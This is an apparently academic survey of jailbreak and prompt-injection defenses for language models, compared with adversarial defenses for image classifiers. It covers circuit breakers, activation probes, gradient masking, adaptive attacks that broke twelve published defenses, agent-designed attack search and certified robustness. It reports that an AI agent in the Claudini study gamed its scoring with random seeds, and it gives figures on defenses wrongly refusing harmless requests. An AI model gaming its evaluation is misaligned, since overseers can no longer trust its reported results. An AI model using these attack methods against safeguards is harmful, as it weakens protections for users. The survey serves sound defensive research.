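Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on LLaVA-NeXT, a multimodal model built on Mistral, using 133 harmful requests that each came with a picture. They left the image encoder and adapter unchanged and trained only the language model. Without an attack, the original model complied with 77.4% of the requests. An instruction to refuse anything unsafe lowered that to 12.0%, and circuit breakers lowered it to 2.3%. When the attacker optimized the pixels, the model with the safety instruction complied with 96.2% of requests, while the model with circuit breakers complied with 14.3%.

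The model therefore withstood most of the altered images even though nothing had made its vision more robust. But the attack only tried to make the model begin its response with an agreeable phrase. It didn't target the representations that the defense had changed, and an attack that did might succeed more often.

A third test gave Llama 3 tools, such as one for sending email, and 100 requests to do harm with them. When the testers forced the model to begin its reply by calling a tool, the version without circuit breakers complied with 82% of the requests and the version with them complied with 14%. The harmful requests came from the user, so the test doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection.

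### The cost in refusals

On 500 ordinary requests from real users, circuit breakers raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. Zou and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post by outside testers, found a much larger downside on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama 3 refused 4% of these prompts without circuit breakers and 38.5% with them. The same team found that Claude 3 Opus refused only 9%.

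The two collections rank the models differently because one contains ordinary requests, while OR-Bench concentrates on requests near the border between harmless and harmful. Many of Claude's refusals of ordinary requests had nothing to do with danger, such as declining to write stories about copyrighted characters. Circuit breakers cause more mistaken refusals on borderline requests. Llama 3 with circuit breakers refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and asked for treatment "without breaking the law", apparently because the request mentioned lawbreaking. Few users ask such questions, so these mistakes barely affect an average over ordinary requests.

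### The dispute over what circuit breakers add

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, suspected that circuit breakers were a roundabout way of building a classifier. On his account, the model learns to detect harmful text internally and then scrambles its own activations. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, could detect harmful text directly, and the program could then stop the answer. Roger estimated a 70% chance that well-made probes would match or beat circuit breakers on the same data.

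Zou and colleagues then compared circuit breakers with probes that checked every token of the answer. If any token scored above a threshold, the program replaced the whole answer with a refusal. They set the threshold so that probes and circuit breakers refused about the same share of ordinary requests. Across five conditions, Mistral's average attack success rate was 80.6% with no added defense, 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a small neural network as the probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers. For Llama 3, the figures in the same order were 32.6%, 9.0%, 6.8% and 3.1%.

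Roger wrote that the prediction had failed and he had been mostly wrong. The comparison had even favored the probes, because the attacks were not designed to evade them, while attacks on the other model had to overcome its circuit breakers. He still expected the two defenses to perform equally well if someone put as much work into tuning probes as Zou's team had put into circuit breakers.

Roger also found that the protected Llama 3 usually refused at once instead of breaking off partway through a harmful answer. This fits his account of an internal classifier and suggests that the defense often acts on the prompt as well as the answer, as expected given that Zou and colleagues applied the first loss to the user's text too. The finding weakens the claim that the method works by interrupting harmful output.

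Schwinn and Geisler posed a more serious challenge to circuit breakers in 2024, when they repeated the embedding attack with a stronger search and reached a 100% success rate. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for Llama 3 under the same kind of attack. That low figure therefore mostly reflected a weak search, as with the first text attacks on Vicuna.

Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness wasn't specific to that defense. They say the attack assumes unrealistically strong access for a company's private model, since users can't submit embeddings. Someone with the weights can submit them, but retraining the model to comply is usually simpler. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the attack as a sanity check and advise caution about any claim of high robustness to unlimited changes in the embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab's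 proof about unlimited control of a transformer's input vectors also gives a reason to expect such attacks to work.

Dan H defended circuit breakers on the grounds that they make attacks harder. He wrote that the team never claimed to have removed all jailbreaks. He said it had invited people with a reputation for jailbreaking to try Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with related methods, and they had found it very hard to jailbreak. He also said that he cared more about performance than the method, and that a probe that worked equally well would be fine.

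The embedding attacks' 100% success rate is weak evidence of how long someone would need with typed prompts, which is what matters for a company's chatbot. But it does undermine the use of embedding attacks as evidence of robustness. Zou and colleagues had included these attacks to represent the worst case. Optimized text prompts have since bypassed the defense too.

### Training against perturbed inner layers

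Latent adversarial training also acts on inner layers, but it keeps the search for attacks that circuit breakers leave out. It resembles the embedding training that Xhonneux and colleagues proposed, except that the perturbation enters deeper in the model. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and $g$ the remaining layers. The goal is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} L\big(g(h_\ell(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

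where $y$ is the answer the model should give. With $\ell = 0$, the perturbation falls on the embeddings. Search at a deeper layer is a little cheaper, because each gradient has to pass back only through the layers above it.

Perturbing a deeper layer may also imitate real attacks better than perturbing the embeddings. Perturbed embeddings can't add words to a prompt, but added words change the middle-layer activations of the tokens that follow them, and a perturbation at those layers can copy that change. Requests with the same meaning but different wording may lie closer together in the middle layers than at the input, so one small region could cover more of them.

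The protection is guaranteed to cover a prompt $x'$ only if $\|h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x)\| \leq \epsilon$ and the training has found the worst $\delta$. Nobody knows in advance how far a new jailbreak will move the activations. As with embeddings, a larger $\epsilon$ also covers activations that no prompt can produce, and it may cover the activations of harmless requests that the model should answer.

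The altered-activations test on Llama 3 shows the weakness that latent adversarial training is meant to fix. With ordinary refusal training, the model complied with 91.2% of requests when its activations were shifted along a fixed direction associated with harm. Circuit breakers reduced that to 8.7% without training on any perturbations. However, the test used one direction per layer for all requests, whereas latent adversarial training would search for the worst perturbation for each request.

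### Probes in production

Companies have since adopted probes because they require little extra computation. The model has already computed its activations, so the only added work is running a very small classifier. Anthropic's most efficient filter design uses a probe to screen all traffic, and Google has added probes to Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of probes that detect requests for help with hacking.

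The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation vector of token $j$ and $w$ is a learned vector. An average fails when a short harmful request sits inside a very long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones each score $-1$, the average is about $-0.999$, which looks harmless.

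Taking the highest score instead would catch the request but cause false alarms. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the alarm about 59% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues take a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and use the highest average.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
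|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.13% | 0.5% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 0.0% | 43.97% | 0.8% | 3.94% |
| Chosen probe, ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

All these probes were trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones would have been 22 times as expensive. The chosen probe classified prompts about as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone still had a lower error than Flash, though the error bars were wide.

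The results in the last column are the most worrying. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the prompts for that column by hiding each harmful request in a narrative, and another program checked that answers to the new prompts were still harmful. Gemini made one attempt per request and had no access to the probe, yet the chosen probe missed more than two in five of these prompts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The probes also read only the prompt, even though a harmful answer is often recognizable by itself.

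Probes can therefore screen for ordinary misuse and familiar jailbreaks with little compute, so the more compute-intensive classifier can be reserved for difficult cases. But reading the model's internal activations has not made classifiers robust to someone who rewrites the request.

### Following a prompt through the layers

Attackers who know how a monitor reads a model's activations can often find prompts that escape it. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to make this harder by using all the layers together. At each layer, their detector records how the nearest harmless prompts in a reference collection rank among a new prompt's neighbors. It flags the new prompt if the sequence of ranks looks unlike those of harmless prompts.

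In one study, the model's internal representations of harmless prompts stayed near those of other harmless prompts in every layer. Jailbreaks tended to start near plainly harmful requests and move toward the harmless ones in later layers, which is presumably why the model complies. The study's detector learns only what harmless sequences of representations look like, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

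On Llama 2, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. On Vicuna, it still caught 85% of jailbreaks when the attacker knew about the detector and optimized against it.

The 85% is a good result for a white-box test, but the detector's own developers reported it, as was the case with early claims for the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner later broke. The 5% false alarm rate is also too high for a large service. It is about a hundred times the refusal rate of Anthropic's least compute-intensive filter. Both models tested were small and already three years old.

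### Combining inner layers in an image classifier

In image classifiers, too, an attack may not fully change what the intermediate layers represent. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found that when an attack made a classifier label a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly represented a dog. They attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the predictions, so an attack would have to change many layers' predictions at once.

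Averaging the layers' scores would allow one layer with badly wrong scores to determine the result. Suppose four layers score "dog" 2 points above "car", and a fifth scores "car" 20 points above "dog". On average, "car" wins by 2.4 points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead used a rule called CrossMax, which first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score from all of that label's scores. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking score for each label, such as the third highest. In the example, the third-highest scores are 0 for "dog" and $-2$ for "car", so "dog" wins.

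The classifier also received four copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts to imitate the eye's constant movement. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without any adversarial training, it reached robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories. They measured both using AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result was close to the best then on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 result was above the best.

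In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the classifier from the released code and attacked it.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best adaptive attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The retrained classifier scored lower under AutoAttack than the 72% in the original paper, which had used larger models and longer training. Gradient masking explains the much larger fall under adaptive attacks. The random noise changed the gradient at every step, and CrossMax made the gradient a poor guide to nearby adversarial images. When the testers created adversarial images using a version that averaged the layers, then tried them on the real defense, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the noise and searching for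 longer removed most of the remaining robust accuracy.

They also tested whether the original attack could find adversarial images that were known to exist. They retrained the last layer so that every image had a nearby one with a different label, but the attack found one only 60% of the time. The brute-force test of text attacks on GPT-2 used the same principle.

Fort found that a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation had allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. The figures above come from the corrected attack, run on 100 test images. They show some robustness, since ordinary networks score zero, but far less than the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' network keeps under AutoAttack.

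Fort and Lakshminarayanan were also confident in their classifier because, when they optimized a picture against it, the changes looked like the target object instead of noise, as they often do with robust networks. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that the changes could look meaningful even when the classifier was still easy to fool.

### Whether language models represent harm

The inner layers of an image classifier represent things like dogs and cars, each of which is the correct label for some pictures. There is no reason to expect them to represent "wrong label", so circuit breakers would have no such representation to act on. A defender can look for layers whose predictions differ or for unusual activations, but an attacker who knows this can optimize against both checks.

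A language model is trained on a lot of text about weapons, fraud and what people think of them, and its activations contain information about whether a text is harmful. After twenty minutes of training, circuit breakers could use that information to defend against attacks that were not used in training. Even a linear probe reduced the average success rate of attacks on Mistral by about three quarters. The protected Llama 3 also refused a request about putting one's boss to sleep forever, even though the request contains no alarming words.

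But this information seems to be a collection of cues that usually accompany harmful subjects, rather than a single representation of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one of six categories of harm at a time, each version worked best on its own category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, generalized better to other categories than training on cybercrime did. If all harmful text shared one representation, the choice of category should have mattered little. The refusals on OR-Bench and the stories that Gemini's probe missed also suggest a collection of cues, since a harmless question can contain them and a disguised request can avoid them.

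Language models offer defenders a representation of harm that a probe can detect, which ordinary image classifiers lack, but this advantage comes from the kind of failure rather than from the use of text. An image model trained to block violent pictures would also have to represent violence, and a developer could probe that representation. A language model acting as an agent can lack a useful representation of harm. When a prompt injection makes it forward a contract, for example, its activations may look ordinary. A probe would instead have to detect that the user had not asked for the action, and a representation of that may be harder to find.

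## Whether language models look robust because the attacks are weak

Circuit breakers looked strong until someone attacked the model's embeddings with a better search. Several other defenses, for both images and text, have also lost most of their apparent robustness under stronger attacks. If this pattern is general, language models may seem easier to harden only because the attacks used to test them are weaker than those used on image classifiers.

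### What a failed attack proves

Let $R$ be the share of test inputs that no permitted attack can break, and $R_A$ the share on which one particular attack $A$ fails. Since $A$ can succeed only where success is possible,

$$R \leq R_A.$$

A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. If an attack succeeds on 5% of inputs, the true robustness could be anywhere from zero to 95%. Trying more attacks can lower the bound, but only a proof can show that robustness is above some level. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry between the attacker, who has to find one way past a defense, and the defender, who has to show that there is none.

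The upper bound is still informative if we have reason to think the attack is close to the best possible. We often do for images, because repeated searches from different starting points end at nearly the same loss. Text attacks usually give us no such reason, and GCG was still improving when Howe and colleagues stopped running it.

### Masked gradients in image classifiers

Some defenses for image classifiers masked the gradient, which hid adversarial images from the attacker's search without removing them. Vision researchers learned from these defenses how misleading a failed attack can be. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways to mask a gradient. A defense can include a step such as rounding that has no useful gradient, add randomness so that the gradient differs on every run, or make the computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defenses accepted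 at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks lowered accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% with perturbations limited to about half the size.

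Developers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences and broke all of them using only known techniques. Many of the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense but had not adapted it to their own.

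One of the thirteen defenses kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. A very small change to the picture altered which activations survived, so the loss jumped up and down and its gradient was useless to an attacker. With adversarial training added, the developers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, and their attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, so adding the defense made the model less robust.

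Another was the generative classifier of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma. Fetaya and colleagues had already cast doubt on its results on natural images. Tramèr and colleagues found that its scores were so noisy that when they submitted the same unaltered picture repeatedly, the classifier mislabeled it 5% to 10% of the time. Trying a few thousand random perturbations per image brought its accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. The gradient attacks in the original tests had been much less effective.

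### The warning signs on text

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- Random guessing finds adversarial images that the gradient misses.
- A larger perturbation bound doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no bound at all still fails on some images.

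The last sign can only mean that the search is poor, because an attacker with no bound could swap in a different picture. But a defense that shows none of the five signs may still be unsound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although it doesn't cover every case.

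Text attacks often show these signs even on models with no defense designed to mask anything. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that automated attacks usually succeed well under 100% of the time on undefended language models, even though the attacker may type anything. People who write jailbreaks by hand do better than programs that can use the model's weights. In the 2023 brute-force test on GPT-2, random guessing would have beaten the best search method of the time.

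In vision, a tester who gets such a result knows to fix the attack. With text, the result is so common that testers can't use it to tell a masked defense from an ordinary model, and Schwinn and colleagues conclude that the checks need rethinking.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated for language models what Tramèr and colleagues had done for images. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using whichever general method seemed most likely to work against each. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

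| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of the best automated attack reported |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra text in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | 100% |
| Further training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
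| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The adaptive attack succeeded far more often than static attacks did. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which make the user's request more prominent, let through as few as 1% of the ready-made injections in a standard benchmark. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The adaptive attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design.

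The circuit breaker result matters most for the dispute over language models. Zou and colleagues had reported average attack success rates of 9.8% and 3.8% for their two protected models. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with ordinary text on HarmBench, the same collection of requests, so the defense also fails against attackers who can't alter embeddings. Their attacker was a language model that improved through practice. They gave it a description of the defense and scored its attempts using the protected model's output probabilities, which a chatbot user doesn't normally see.

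Nasr and colleagues argue that the three training-based defenses failed because, as in vision, training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect against new ones. This explanation fits circuit breakers poorly, because that method trains on harmful answers rather than on attacks. The attacker may instead have found prompts whose harmful answers lacked the cues the model had learned.

The researchers tested different defenses on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated attackers sometimes learned to fool the grader instead of the model.

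They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to inject instructions into AI agents, for $20,000 in prizes. The competitors defeated every challenge despite having limited information about the systems. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the competitors in 100%. The comparison favors the competitors because it sets the pooled efforts of hundreds of people against one program. But successful attacks existed in the 31% of scenarios where the search found none, so a tester who had only the search would have reported 31% robustness when the true figure was zero.

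The reverse is true in vision, where a simple program finds adversarial images far better than any person can. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini contrasted image classifiers with compiled software, in which people have to find bugs one by one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a language model is more like testing software.

### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

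Automated search has improved since then, partly because AI agents now help design it. *Claudini*, a study released in March 2026 and since updated, gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a program that scored new ones. The agents wrote and revised programs that search for adversarial prompts, rather than writing the prompts themselves, and each program had the same compute budget in testing.

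One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that judges whether a message is safe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not seen, the best existing algorithm fooled it 47.5% of the time. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and their best algorithm succeeded 80% of the time. An algorithm from a separate run reached 75%. The model and the budget were the same throughout, so the 32.5-point gap between the best old and new algorithms is due only to the weakness of the earlier attacks.

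The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. After extensive tuning, the best existing algorithm made it output a chosen word in 82% of cases, and the best agent-designed algorithms did so in every case. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models, with random strings of tokens as the target outputs, so the gain came from better general search rather than from adapting to this defense.

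Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with GCG alone instead of the full library, its best algorithm was much worse. *Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, which seems right because stronger models have since appeared. It also argues that a new defense should have to survive this kind of attack before anyone believes it is robust.

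That goes against the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own analysis. *Claudini* is only partial evidence against it, because it improved one family of white-box searches, and a new defense may call for a different goal or kind of attack. It also cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, in which the best agents broke 21% of real defenses against adversarial examples but 75% of simplified exercises. Agents can also mislead their users. After about 95 attempts in one run, Claude began to game the scoring, for example by trying many random seeds, which improved its training score but not its results on new requests.

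### Testing the whole defended system

A search can also fail because it targets only part of the defended system. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested attacks on Llama-3-8B protected by a filter that blocks prompts whose wording is too improbable. A search that optimized against the whole system, including the filter, succeeded on 88.0% of 50 harmful requests, compared with 8.0% for a search that used the same number of steps but optimized against the language model alone. A developer who had run only the narrower test could have reported 92% robustness. With five times as many steps, the full attack reached 99.3%.

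Other details of the test mattered nearly as much. Success fell to 9.3% when the program running the search tokenized the text slightly differently from the program running the model. It fell to 42.7% when the search used gradients to choose its candidates, an average of three runs that scored 4%, 42% and 82%. A search that does better without gradients would be a warning sign in vision, but here it agrees with Cardoso and colleagues' finding that gradients rank tokens poorly.

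Chen and colleagues then compared an attacker who knew the complete system with one who prepared the attack on the undefended model. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B refused in each case.

| Defense | Attacker doesn't know the defense | Attacker knows the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
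| Safety reminder in the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Adversarially tuned text in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random hiding of tokens | 100% | 80% |

The four defenses without randomness did equally badly on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, where none scored above 2%. The score is the percentage of answers that contain a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. An answer that neither refused nor helped the attacker would therefore count as a successful attack, so the scores of 0% may overstate the harm.

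The two defenses that use randomness still look strong, but Chen and colleagues don't believe the figures. Their attacker could add 20 tokens, which is enough to make a harmful request harmless and change the right answer for any detector. They conclude that the randomness mostly hindered the attacker's search, as it had in the image defenses of 2018.

### Certificates for text and for images

When attacks are this unreliable, a proof can at least set a lower bound on robustness. Chen and colleagues use randomized smoothing, a method from image classification. They start with a detector that scores a prompt 1 if it looks harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Their method makes many copies of the prompt, hides each token in each copy with probability $\beta$, and averages the detector's scores. It flags the prompt if the average is at least a threshold $\tau$.

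Suppose the average for the original prompt is $p_A$, and an attacker replaces $d$ of its tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the program hides all $d$ of the changed positions, and the copy then looks exactly like a copy of the original. In the worst case, the detector misses every copy in which a changed token is visible. These make up a share $1-\beta^d$ of all copies, so the average for the altered prompt is at least

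$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

If this lower limit is still at or above $\tau$, no replacement of $d$ tokens can evade the detector. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p_A = 0.995$, the limit is 0.095 for one changed token, 0.005 for two and below zero for three. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.000046, so the certified radius in this example is two tokens.

Their measured averages are close to that. For a detector made from GPT-4o, the average certified radius over 50 harmful requests was 2.00 when the program hid tokens and 2.02 when it replaced them at random. The proof covers only the detector's decision to flag these requests, not what a chatbot would write or a prompt that the attacker has lengthened.

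The low threshold makes the radius look more useful than it is. The system must flag a prompt as harmful if about one in 22,000 of its random copies looks harmful, and checking for this takes tens of thousands of detector runs. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless benchmark questions, but they have no independent estimate of how often it would flag ordinary prompts by mistake. In the settings where they tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the average radius fell to zero because, at $\beta = 0.1$, even one changed token can lower the average over random copies by 0.9.

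The larger radius of 6.41 comes from a different setting, meant to resemble attacks that add text to the end of a request. The detector was Llama-3-8B, and $\beta$ was 0.25. The program left the first ten tokens unchanged, added padding after the request, and randomized everything after the tenth token. The radius counts replacements within that randomized region, so it doesn't guarantee safety against an attacker who appends six tokens.

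More noise gives a larger radius, which becomes infinite when the program randomizes every token in the region. The attacker's changes then have no effect because they don't reach the detector, but the detector also can't determine whether the added text has changed the meaning of the request.

For images, the noise is a random amount added to every pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the classifier chooses the right label for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, the share for an altered picture at Euclidean distance $d$ is at least

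$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The label is certain to survive as long as this is above one half, so the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, with $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that allows each value to change by about 2.7 of its 255 steps. Over an ImageNet photograph, it allows less than half a step. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii for images are typically smaller than changes that people can't see.

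A radius of 0.58 can't be converted into a radius of 2.02, because the first is a distance between pictures and the second is a number of replaced tokens. Replacing a single token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while altering a single pixel almost never changes what a picture shows. The radii also cover very different sets of inputs. For a 15-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, two replacements can produce about 260 billion prompts, while an attacker with 20 free tokens can choose from about $10^{94}$ strings.

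It would be fairer to compare how close each certificate comes to the point where the right answer changes. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens someone could replace in each request before it stopped being harmful, and the average was 2.12. The certificate of 2.02 is therefore nearly as large as it could usefully be, whereas image certificates stop far short of changes that would confuse a person. But the gap was small mostly because the requests were short. When Chen and colleagues lengthened each request by repeating it five times, the estimate rose to 14.60 tokens, while the best certified average for Llama-3-8B was 6.84.

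### Why the two fields' scores cannot be compared

Even without certificates, a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 and an attack success rate of 10% on a chatbot are different kinds of quantity. For a perturbation bound $\epsilon$, robust accuracy estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{D(x,x')\leq\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = c(x)\}\Big],$$

the share of images that keep their correct label $c(x)$ under every permitted change. It is a property of the classifier and the bound, although testers need an attack to estimate it. For $n$ harmful requests $g_1, \dots, g_n$, attack success rate is

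$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f(A_B(g_i)),\, g_i\big),$$

where $A_B(g_i)$ is the prompt that attack $A$ finds with budget $B$, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 if the answer is harmful. The attack, the budget and the judge are all part of the definition. A better search can raise the rate while the model stays the same, as *Claudini* did with OpenAI's safeguard model.

The bound also makes robust accuracy useful for measuring progress, because every image classifier would score zero without it. Open prompts have no such bound, and the worst case for most chatbots is probably close to total failure, since testers who try hard enough nearly always find an attack that works. A low attack success rate on open prompts therefore mainly reflects how hard the testers looked.

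Comparing the 90% of jailbreak attempts that fail with the 74% of images that survive attack therefore means comparing an incomplete search of an unlimited space with a fairly thorough search of a tiny one. Howe and colleagues' test of spam filters is closer to the image case because attackers could add only ten tokens, which also limited their search, and the test also counted wrong labels.

### Attacker cost and closed systems

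Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much computation their attacks used, because they wanted to know whether each defense worked at all. Defenders of language-model safeguards can reply that real attackers have limited computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense that can be broken with a day of computing on rented processors offers no real security, unlike encryption, which would take more computation to break than anyone can perform.

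But a company running a chatbot can also hinder attackers by banning their accounts. If one attempt in a hundred works and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If the company bans the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 9.6%. Attackers can open new accounts, which weakens this protection but doesn't eliminate it. The number of expert hours needed to break a system measures this protection better than a success rate does, and that number has grown for some deployed systems.

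White-box tests may also overstate the danger to closed systems. Chen and colleagues say that their near-zero results don't make the defenses useless, because practical attackers usually know less. In their comparison, four defenses that failed completely against an informed attacker stopped at least 98% of the attacks prepared without knowledge of the defenses. The attacks in *Claudini* also need the target's weights, so they can't be run directly on a company's private model.

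This reply has limits, because an attacker can adapt without the weights. The people in the competition never had access to the weights, and the search against MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information that the defense was present. Nobody adjusted the attacks that failed in Chen's comparison after seeing how the defended system responded.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some things secret, but only if the secret is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a safeguard's design usually doesn't, because people learn about it by testing it and a company can't quickly redesign it after a leak. Secrecy also makes claims harder to check. Rando and colleagues accept that layered, partly secret systems have reduced harm, but warn that outsiders can't test such systems rigorously or repeat each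 other's results.

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot is safe enough this year should therefore care most about how much an attack costs. Finding out whether text generators are inherently more robust than image classifiers requires white-box tests with the strongest attack available, because secrecy and account bans would protect either kind of model.

### Simpler objectives

A typical jailbreak test combines a disputed definition of harm, a search that optimizes something only loosely related to harm, and a judge that may be wrong or may change when its owner updates it. Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should stop measuring all of this at once and use narrower tests that a program can score. Such a test could check whether a model ever uses a particular slur, or measure how far an attack raises the probability of a chosen harmless answer. They also want open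 models, shared code and public leaderboards, which made results on images comparable.

They expected outsiders to break fewer language-model defenses than image defenses, because the tests cost so much more. Within the year, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defenses. But several members of that team worked at the largest AI companies, so most researchers may still be unable to afford such tests.

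Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that narrow tests can miss real dangers. Simple rewordings of harmful requests, found by people rather than optimization programs, have defeated most leading models. Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes likewise remained vulnerable to fog and changes of color. Rando and colleagues would separate demonstrations on real systems, which can reveal urgent problems, from work on well-defined tasks, which can show whether the science is advancing. One such task is finding jailbreaks that use only a prefix of fixed length.

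Schwinn and colleagues propose a direct test of whether attacks are too weak. A developer would train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden trigger, then challenge others to extract the key. Everyone would know that a successful prompt exists, so any failure would be due to the attack. But if the model's responses gave no sign that a guess was close, even an excellent search would fail. The result would then reveal little about jailbreaks, where a partly successful prompt often shows the attacker what to try next.
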